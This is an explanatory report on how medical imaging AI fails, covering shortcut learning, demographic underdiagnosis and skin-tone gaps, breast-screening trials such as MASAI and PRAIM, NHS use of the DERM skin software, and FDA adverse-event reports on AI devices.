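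Someone can find such groups by labeling every subgroup in advance, which requires thinking of them all, or by reading through the errors, as the radiologist did. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried using a computer to cluster the collapsed-lung images by how similarly the network represented them. Drains were present in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error one. The same method failed to isolate the subgroups in a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual audit, which compares results by recorded attributes such as age and sex, can't detect a subgroup that isn't recorded.

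Later studies have repeatedly found the drain problem. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that networks scored images with drains higher for collapsed lung in two datasets, in both sexes and even when the patient's lung was not collapsed. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), researchers have seen a similar pattern in several newer models trained on both images and text.

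### Women, younger patients and Black patients

If a hidden subgroup coincides with a social group, the errors also become a matter of fairness. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on 707,626 chest X-rays from three US hospitals and measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with some disease whom the network labelled "no finding". At the Boston hospital, the only one with records of race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was also higher for Hispanic women than for white women. In the NIH data, however, the rate was higher for men and for patients over 80, although very few patients were that old.

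Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the study could not separate a biased network from biased data. Part of their argument concerns how common disease is in each group. In the Stanford data, 9% of the Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. The odds of "no finding" are therefore about 0.10 in the older group and 0.27 in the younger, or 2.7 times higher. An ambiguous image that gives an older woman a 30% chance of "no finding" would give a younger woman about 54%. With a single threshold of 50%, the software labels only the younger woman "no finding". It will therefore miss more of the young women who are ill, even though its probabilities are correct.

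The labels are a separate problem. A computer program extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and when other researchers compared some of the Stanford labels with radiologists' own readings, "no finding" scored only 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If doctors had also overlooked disease more often in some groups, the test labels would contain the same mistakes as the training labels. A network that copied the doctors' bias would then look accurate, and one that spotted the overlooked disease would look wrong. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu published a second objection, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), in the same journal.

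Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had partly anticipated these points. They argued that random label noise should increase errors in both directions, but the groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. This is a good answer to the point about random noise but not to the one about prevalence, because a network that leans towards "no finding" for young patients would produce the same pattern. On prevalence, they replied that a group whose disease goes undetected more often is worse off whatever the reason. Both sides can be right. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since adjusting thresholds can compensate for a difference in prevalence, while labels that repeat doctors' mistakes need relabelling.

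### Skin cancer on dark skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, designed a test that avoids most of these objections. They collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, each with a biopsy result, so the labels did not depend on anyone's reading of the photograph. Where they could, they matched patients with dark and light skin by diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photograph. The two groups had nearly the same number of cancers, so prevalence could not explain a difference in performance between them.

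Three existing algorithms were tested on photographs of biopsied lesions, each at the threshold that suited its original data. ModelDerm flagged 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of the 48 on dark skin. DeepDerm flagged 34 of the cancers on light skin and 11 of those on dark skin. The third algorithm had poor sensitivity on every skin tone. The algorithms' reported AUCs were about 0.9 on their own test images, but between 0.56 and 0.67 on these photographs. Some drop was likely because biopsied lesions tend to be ambiguous. Three dermatologists who judged the same photographs also did worse on dark skin, with a sensitivity of 59%, compared with 72% on light skin. Many developers use dermatologists' opinions of photographs as training labels, so these errors can also enter the training data.

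More recent work suggests that skin tone is only part of the problem. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review pooling earlier results, reports an average AUC gap of 0.07 between dark and light skin. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of skin tone and unfamiliar diseases. They froze four networks and fitted only a simple final step to each new set of labelled pictures. The scores below are the share of correct labels, averaged over the categories. Random guessing among the seven categories of unfamiliar conditions would score about 0.14.

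| Network | Skin cancers and similar growths | Mostly eczema, infections and other non-cancers | The same, with ten labelled examples per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on skin cancer | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| DermLIP (skin images and text) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| MONET (skin images and text) | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| DINOv3 (general photographs) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The gap between skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18, and the cancer network did worst on the lightest skin. This contradicts Daneshjou and colleagues less than it seems to, because Kunwor and colleagues measured the gap on the same Stanford photographs only after fitting the final step to some of them. Daneshjou and colleagues had already found that further training on those photographs closed the gap. Kunwor and colleagues' skin-tone groups were also small, at 55 to 77 images each. Still, a clinic that mostly sees eczema and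 ringworm would gain little from a cancer classifier whose only improvement was a wider range of skin tones.

### Do larger models fail less?

DermLIP and MONET are foundation models, networks that developers train on large, broad collections of images, often paired with text, and then adapt to many tasks. Their performance fell less than the cancer classifier's when the diseases changed. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) reports a similar advantage for tissue slides, with twelve foundation models performing better than older networks on altered images and unfamiliar data. Increasing model size helped only up to a point, and mid-sized models did as well as the largest or better.

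The shortcuts are still there, however. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), De Jong and colleagues evaluated ten foundation models for tissue slides. In nine of them, the model's internal description of a slide was enough to identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy. A model can encode the hospital without using it in a diagnosis, but *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) provides evidence that models often do use it. Most models performed worse as the researchers tied the hospital more closely to the diagnosis in the training data, much as in the 2018 pneumonia experiment.

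Classifiers also still make more errors on some groups of patients than on others. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested CheXzero, a foundation model that learned from chest X-rays and their written reports. On 666 Stanford X-rays, it matched or beat three radiologists at finding three conditions, including fluid around the lungs. But its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did, especially between white men and Black women. In dermatology, *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that two general medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, did worst on the darkest skin type, with accuracies of 28.1% and 9.8%. Those figures come from the developers of a competing model.

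Some of these gaps may again reflect which diseases each group has. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels. The models' overall accuracy still hid a collapse in accuracy on particular findings, so the problem of hidden subgroups, which researchers first described in earlier networks, persists in these newer models.

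### Do repairs carry over to another hospital?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, some with standard training and others with methods meant to equalise errors between groups or to remove information about age, sex and race. With standard training, the miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several of the methods closed that gap in Boston with little loss of AUC, though fairer networks often gave less reliable probabilities.

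The researchers then ran the networks on five other collections of X-rays. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but in 5 of 16 combinations of condition and patient attribute, the networks with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. For example, a network trained at Stanford missed disease equally often in men and women there, but in Boston its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

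Choosing the network that held the least demographic information worked better at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap between patient groups at the original hospital. But it doesn't guarantee a fair result at any particular hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes a study of tissue slides by Kömen and colleagues in which standardising the colours and correcting for differences between hospitals still left a drop in performance.

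Adapting the software locally looks more promising. The skin foundation models reached most of their attainable performance with only ten labelled examples per category, though the cancer classifier did not. But Kunwor and colleagues tested this on American images, not in the poorly resourced clinics it was meant for. Daneshjou and colleagues tested their repair on photographs from the same clinics that supplied the extra training images. A hospital would therefore have to check any repair on its own patients. An American hospital may be the first to test the software on outside data, because the FDA did not require external validation as of 2024, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues.

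### Outpatients, COVID-19 patients and emergency arrivals

Distribution shift could cause many false alarms among outpatients with a cough. The Indiana X-rays all came from outpatients, and about 1% showed pneumonia. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of cases, Zech and colleagues' network had a specificity of 71% at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 23% in Indiana. Among 1,000 outpatients like those in Indiana, it would flag about 10 people with pneumonia and 760 without.

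A shortcut could hide a COVID-19 infection. Suppose a patient's X-ray would otherwise score 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, but the hospital uses side markers like those on the NIH images. If the marker divides the odds by 280, as in DeGrave and colleagues' example, the score falls to about 6%. Staff relying on the software might then put the patient in a ward with uninfected people. The same could happen to every infected patient at that hospital, because their X-rays would all have the same marker.

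A long wait is dangerous for people who arrive at an emergency department with an untreated collapsed lung. If the hospital orders its queue of scans with software like the network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, scans that show a chest drain will tend to move forward. Patients with drains, whom doctors have already treated, would then go to the front, and someone with sudden chest pain and no drain could wait behind them.

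## How often diagnostic systems in clinical use are wrong

Researchers notice when a network overlooks an untreated collapsed lung in a test set because a radiologist has already labelled the scan, but a working hospital may have no such label. When software flags a healthy woman's mammogram, further tests reveal the mistake within weeks. But if it misses a tumour and nobody else looks at the image, the mistake stays hidden until the patient finds a lump or the next screening round detects the tumour.

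Someone therefore has to look for false negatives. A doctor can check every case the software cleared, which is quick but misses whatever the doctor also overlooks. Another way is to wait and see which patients turn out to be ill, but that takes years and also picks up disease that began after the scan.

Studies that count only the cancers found at screening make both human readers and software look more accurate than they are, because they leave out cancers found later. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening*, a review of software errors on mammograms, includes some studies of this kind, in which 0.64% to 0.71% of women had cancer. The figure was 0.71% to 1.22% in studies that also followed the women for a year or two and added the cancers found in that time.

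Simulated cases avoid the problem because the correct diagnosis is already known. In a study Microsoft published in October 2026, its MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through such cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. But every patient in those cases had something to diagnose, so the result doesn't show how often the system would miss disease in a screening clinic where nearly everyone is healthy.

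### The Swedish trial

Breast screening has the best evidence on missed diagnoses because programmes invite the same women back every few years and record interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between rounds, after a screening exam found nothing.

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this with reading supported by software, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022. In the software group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software scored as low risk, and two read those it scored as high risk. The software also marked suspicious spots for the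 radiologists. The counts below cover two years of follow-up and come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
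| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the software would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than two radiologists. It narrowly met that limit, with an estimated 12% fewer interval cancers and a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that the software group was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better.

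The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but most of the increase comes from additional cancers found at screening rather than from fewer misses. Sensitivity here is the share of screening-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. If the software group had found only 262 cancers at screening and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76.2%. The drop in interval cancers thus explains about 2.4 of the 6.7 percentage points, and the 76 additional cancers explain the rest.

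Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the software group and 355 in the other. Chance may account for part of the difference. The software probably also led to earlier diagnosis of some cancers that would otherwise have turned up at the next screening round. Other cases may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that grow so slowly they would never have harmed the woman. Later rounds with the same women should help separate these explanations.

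The interval cancers in the software group also looked less dangerous. That group had 38 tumours larger than two centimetres, compared with 48 in the other group, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive, and the numbers are small.

MASAI can't show how many cancers the software would miss by itself, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. ecancer also lists other limits, which matter because classifiers can transfer poorly between hospitals. The trial used one software product and one type of mammography machine in one country, its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers did not record the women's ethnicity.

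### Was the cancer visible?

Some interval cancers aren't a reader's mistake, because the tumour grew quickly after a normal exam or didn't show up in dense breast tissue. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who knew where each tumour had appeared re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged 8 of the cancers to be plain misses. Another 10 had faint but significant signs on the images, 9 had faint, nonspecific signs, and 19 had none. A program that had scored the same images marked the right spot in 16 cases and a wrong one in 11.

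Estimates quoted by ecancer suggest that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. In the MASAI group screened without software, that would be one avoidable miss for every 1,900 to 2,800 women. The figure is rough and relies on hindsight, since a reader who knows that a tumour is there will see signs that nobody would act on among several hundred normal exams.

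Newer software has not obviously helped with interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a later one. The later version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

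Some groups of women may get even less benefit. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women with previous breast surgery or a metal clip left from a biopsy. The software had marked the right place in only three of their 18 interval cancers. But half of the 18 were found on MRI scans, so some of them may not have been visible on a mammogram.

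### The German programme

PRAIM, the German study, is much larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software used in the study. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. It tags more than half of all exams as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" warns the radiologist only if they have already judged the exam to be normal.

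Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for tests. These are adjusted estimates, and the raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used Vara's viewer to read the exams tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. This moved cancers into the group read without the software and made the software look less useful than it was. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the exams, and the result held up in a range of checks, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed the correction.

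The most useful figures on missed cancers concern the exams that the software tagged as normal. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 such exams across the two groups, which is about 0.17 per 1,000 and accounts for 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective study from Norway with similar results for a different use of software. Sending only high-risk exams to a radiologist for a second read could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

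The 45 cancers are a minimum, because the count leaves out tumours that the radiologists also missed. Radiologists found 25 cancers among the exams tagged normal (0.23 per 1,000) when neither of them used the software, and 20 (0.13 per 1,000) when at least one did. They may look less carefully at an exam that already has a normal tag, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on those exams, against 30 seconds on exams with no tag or warning. But the difference could also be due to chance, since the counts are small, or to which exams radiologists chose to read with the software.

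These figures matter more now that Vara's software is certified to report normal exams without a radiologist. Eisemann and colleagues had calculated what would happen if nobody read the exams tagged normal. Reading workload would fall by 56.7%, and the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without software, because the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses after radiologists changed their minds, while skipping the tagged exams would have missed 20. I find the arithmetic persuasive for a screening programme as a whole, but the 20 women whose cancers were missed would be different women from the 204.

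PRAIM does not yet show how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed. Its minimum follow-up of 200 days was long enough to confirm diagnoses made at screening but too short to count interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to count those after two to three years. Overdiagnosis is also a concern, because more than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive.

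### Radiologists' own misses

Even two radiologists together miss a fair number of cancers. The Swedish pairs detected 73.8% of cancers, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports detection rates of 69.9% to 71.7% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* provides the best comparison of software alone with one radiologist alone. Researchers ran Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services and checked the results against 39 months of follow-up. The last column below is calculated from the published detection rates.

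| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 54.1% | 94.3% | 7.9 |
| First radiologist alone | 43.7% | 95.2% | 9.7 |

Both sensitivities are much lower than the Swedish ones, mainly because a cancer counted as missed if the reader did not flag it and it was found within 39 months. Britain screens women every three years, so this period extends past the next screening and probably includes many tumours that were tiny or absent at the first. The comparison between the two readers is still fair because both were judged by the same standard. The software would have missed about two fewer cancers per 1,000 women and wrongly flagged about nine more healthy women.

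The researchers then ran the software on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset the threshold because the images differed too much from the earlier ones. Such differences are one reason to be careful with averages. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, reports a pooled AUC of 0.89 for software working alone, but estimates that the AUC in a new programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

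### Retinal photographs

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports that IDx-DR, which works without a doctor's check, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% in American primary care clinics. Those figures cover only patients whose photographs the system could grade.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how nurses in Thailand used a Google system that grades eye photographs. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had taken them in rooms that weren't dark enough. Rejecting an image is safer than guessing and isn't a misclassification, but the patient then had to see a specialist, possibly far away, even if a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy.

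A later Thai study had better results. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, tested the system on more than 7,600 patients. It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists reading the same photographs caught 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both.

### Skin lesions in the NHS

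The British health service now uses DERM, autonomous software made by the London company Skin Analytics, to assess suspected skin cancer. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then gives the lesion the most dangerous label that crosses its threshold, even when a harmless one is more likely. If it labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway.

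*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers DERM's use at two hospital trusts between July 2021 and October 2022. A dermatologist checked the photographs of every patient DERM had cleared. This check led to 12 cancer diagnoses among the 1,561 patients cleared by the first version, or 7.7 per 1,000, and none among the 1,783 cleared by its replacement. By the rule of three, the second result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7 per 1,000. Thomas and colleagues, several of whom work for Skin Analytics, concluded that the hospitals could safely drop the check.

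That conclusion depends on the dermatologist having caught every cancer. When the dermatologist agreed with DERM that a lesion was harmless, the patient usually went home without a biopsy, so a cancer that both missed would not be counted. The researchers looked for patients who came back with cancer in the same lesion and found none. But they had used the second version for only about six months, and the search might have missed patients who went to another hospital.

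A commentary with the same main title, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, also objected that DERM had assessed only 10,925 of the 14,500 patients and that the paper did not break down why the others were left out. If the excluded patients had the most ambiguous lesions, the reported sensitivity would be too high. In their *Response*, the researchers accepted part of the point about missing data but argued that it did not substantially change the results, and cited newer figures from about 30,000 lesions.

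*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence as a Medical*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all employees of Skin Analytics, reports on a later and larger set of 90,236 lesions with known outcomes, seen between December 2023 and November 2025. A dermatologist again reviewed every case. Of the lesions DERM called benign, 99.5% were free of cancer. About 5 in every 1,000 were cancers, roughly one of them a melanoma. These figures exclude more than a fifth of the lesions DERM assessed, because their outcomes were unknown.

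Only about 6% of urgent skin referrals in Britain turn out to be cancer, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*, a review by the body that advises the NHS on new treatments and devices. A program that cleared every patient would therefore be right about 94% of the time. That 94% is the baseline for the 99.5% and for the "99% accuracy in diagnosing benign cases" that the BBC's *AI used for skin cancer checks at London hospital* quotes from Chelsea and Westminster Hospital.

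Dermatologists outside the company have published a smaller and less favourable audit. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their hospital in the north-west of England. A remote dermatologist reviewed 311 lesions that DERM could read and that would otherwise have led to a discharge. Four were cancers that DERM had labelled benign, none of them melanomas. That is about 13 per 1,000, more than double the company's rate, although with only four cases the difference could easily be chance. DERM also labelled an invasive melanoma as a pre-cancer, and the patient was seen only because this hospital sends patients with that label to a clinic.

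Earnshaw and colleagues found a sensitivity of 95.3% for DERM and 88.5% for dermatologists, and a specificity of 21% for DERM and 61% for dermatologists. The dermatologists' lower sensitivity doesn't mean that they would have missed more cancers, because the study included only lesions that doctors had found worrying enough to biopsy, and it counted a dermatologist as wrong if cancer was not the first diagnosis on the request form.

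Two studies that NICE reviewed allow a better comparison with doctors. In one, DERM caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97.0%. In the other, DERM caught 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patient in person caught 93.8%. The confidence intervals overlap in both, so there is no good evidence that DERM misses more or fewer cancers than dermatologists do. NICE's external reviewers estimated that if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, adding a professional's check would raise it to about 98%. With 60 cancers per 1,000 referrals, that would reduce the number missed from three to about one.

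Hospitals are nonetheless dropping the dermatologist's second read of cases the software clears, because it takes up time the software was meant to free. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access* says DERM now discharges patients there without a second read. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that hospitals consider starting with a second read and move to autonomous use once they have confidence in the local set-up. For patients with black or brown skin, it recommends keeping the second read throughout a three-year trial period, because the data on them are sparse. In October 2026, Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* announced a rollout across south-east England, which it called the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history.

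NHS England counted more than 650,000 urgent skin referrals in 2023/24 and expects that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases. If DERM cleared 195,000 patients a year and missed 5 cancers per 1,000 of them, the company's own rate, about 1,000 people with skin cancer would be told that their lesion was benign. Dermatologists would miss some of these too. But without a second read, the health service will learn of a missed cancer only if the patient keeps watching the lesion, as advised, and comes back.

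### Brain bleeds and lung clots

In an emergency department, a radiologist normally reads every scan soon after the software does, so misses are found much sooner. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm for the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Voter and colleagues, 2021) compared a commercial program with neuroradiologists' readings of 3,605 emergency head scans at an American hospital. The program had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 97.7%. About one scan in ten showed a bleed, so the program missed roughly 27 bleeds, or 7.5 per 1,000 scans, and raised about 75 false alarms. It was less accurate in patients who had previously had brain surgery.

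Misses per 1,000 scans depend heavily on who is being scanned. The two stroke programs that Ha and colleagues tested each missed 9 blockages in 176 patients, which works out at 51 per 1,000. Their sensitivity was lower, at 83%, but the main reason is that 30% of those patients had a blockage. (The Epic sepsis model, which often comes up in discussions of missed emergencies, was a regression on patient records and not a neural image classifier.)

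In *How artificial intelligence improves radiological interpretation in suspected pulmonary embolism*, Cheikh and colleagues (2022) tested a commercial program for detecting blood clots in the lungs on scans of 1,202 French emergency patients. Radiologists had already diagnosed these patients without the program. Of the 190 patients with a clot, the program missed 14 and the radiologists missed 19, or about 12 and 16 per 1,000 scans. The program raised 43 false alarms, compared with 9 by the radiologists.

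The radiologists missed 19 of the 190 recorded clots and the program missed 14, but they never missed the same one. This is a much better result than for the two stroke programs, which often failed on the same patients. It is slightly overstated, though, since a clot that both missed would probably never have been recorded.

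## Malfunctions, injuries and recalls reported for medical AI

Because radiologists had already read every scan, Cheikh and colleagues could compare the software's results with the radiologists' readings and count the lung clots it missed. Nobody routinely makes that comparison once a product is on sale, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly learns of errors from reports that people send in. These reports go into a public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), and much of the published evidence on injuries from medical AI comes from searches of it.

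### What a report can and can't show

According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, a manufacturer must file a report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report suspected device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year about devices of all kinds.

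A report doesn't prove that the device caused the event, because a suspicion is enough to require one. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* also warns against using the reports to calculate rates or compare devices, since many events go unreported and the agency doesn't know how often hospitals use each product.

Many reports are also late or incomplete. In an analysis of about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, described by MedTech Dive, 71% arrived within the required 30 days and 9.1% took more than 180 days. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) covers a newer study of summary reports, which combine several events. The FDA said it had ended its summary programme in 2019 but kept allowing such reports under exemptions it did not publish. Manufacturers wrongly marked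 11% of the summaries as describing a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

Those two studies cover every kind of device. Reports on AI devices are even less complete, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The event date was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general, and none of the AI reports gave the location.

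### What searches of the database have found

Device codes don't identify AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026). Researchers therefore start with a list of AI products and search for each one by name or clearance number. The totals depend on the list and the matching method. The most recent count comes from the Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026.

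| Sample | AI devices | Reports | What they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from 2015 to October 2021 | 25 with at least one report | 266 | Actual harm in 43 |
| Devices cleared by July 2023 | 691, of which 36 had a report | 489 | 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries, 1 death |
| Babic and colleagues, 2010 to 2023 | 823 | 943 | 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries, 2 deaths |
| Reuters, 2021 to October 2025 | 1,357 on the FDA's list | At least 1,401 | 115 mention software, algorithms or programming |

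Very few of these events are known to involve a wrong label. Of the 266 reports, 184 concerned a single model of mammography machine, typically because its arm moved unexpectedly or a scan stopped halfway. Problems getting data into the device, mostly mechanical ones like these, accounted for 82% of the 266. In 25 reports, the main problem was an incorrect result from the algorithm, such as an inaccurate measurement of bladder volume or heart rate. Of the 43 reports of harm, 23 described patients who received extra X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a scan.

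These reports fall into two groups, faults in the device and mistakes in using it. Device problems made up 248 of the reports, and 33 of those (13%) involved harm. Use problems made up only 18, but 10 of them (56%) involved harm, about four times the rate for device problems. The gap may partly reflect what gets reported. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but may learn of a user's mistake only after an injury.

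In five of the use problems, people used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and saw the result "normal sinus rhythm". The device detects irregular rhythms, and a heart attack can leave the rhythm normal, so the label may have been correct each time. One person delayed seeking emergency care because of the result. The manufacturer attributed all five events to user error. It is reasonable not to blame the algorithm, but the display is still misleading to someone with chest pain.

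Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues found. One is a laboratory system that identifies microbes by comparing their chemical profiles with known ones. Most of its 319 reports describe misidentified microbes, which are classification errors that don't involve images. The other is a blood glucose meter, with 275 reports. The set of 266 excludes glucose meters because their approval documents showed no sign of machine learning. In Babic and colleagues' breakdown, the four most common product types account for 82% of the reports, which doesn't support their statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98%.

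Both deaths in that dataset were reported for the glucose meter, but neither appears to have been caused by it. In one case, a widow told the company that her husband's death was unrelated to the meter. In the other, the user had many health problems and nothing suggested that the meter was the cause.

Even a close reading of the reports often can't establish whether the AI played a part. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports about AI devices. They judged 108 to be possibly related to the AI, and another 148 lacked the detail to tell. The number that involved the AI could therefore be anything up to 256, or 60% of the reports.

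### Sinus surgery, heart monitors and fetal scans

The most serious injuries that Reuters describes involve the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. Until then the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, one of them involving an injury. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more, and at least ten people had been injured. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

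Both stroke patients are suing. One alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Acclarent's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

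The rise in reports is hard to interpret because nobody has published the number of operations. Reports went from fewer than three a year to about 25, so a ninefold increase in use would explain the rise. Publicity about the lawsuits could also have prompted people to report. But a manufacturer could give Integra's reply to almost any report in MAUDE, and it doesn't explain the increase.

It is also unclear whether a wrong label contributed to any of the injuries. TruDi's software uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and to plot the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. If it mislabelled an artery, the path could be dangerous. But most of the injury reports allege a wrong instrument position, which a tracking fault could cause even if every structure was labelled correctly. Some of the evidence in both lawsuits is under a protective order.

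The reports about Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors, which doctors implant under the skin, do concern a classifier's labels, although the input is an electrical signal and not an image. According to at least 16 reports, a monitor failed to recognise an abnormal rhythm or a pause. Medtronic uses a neural network to reduce false alerts, which usually involves a trade-off with missed events, and it acknowledges in its product literature that the network can misclassify real events. None of the reports includes an injury. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each.

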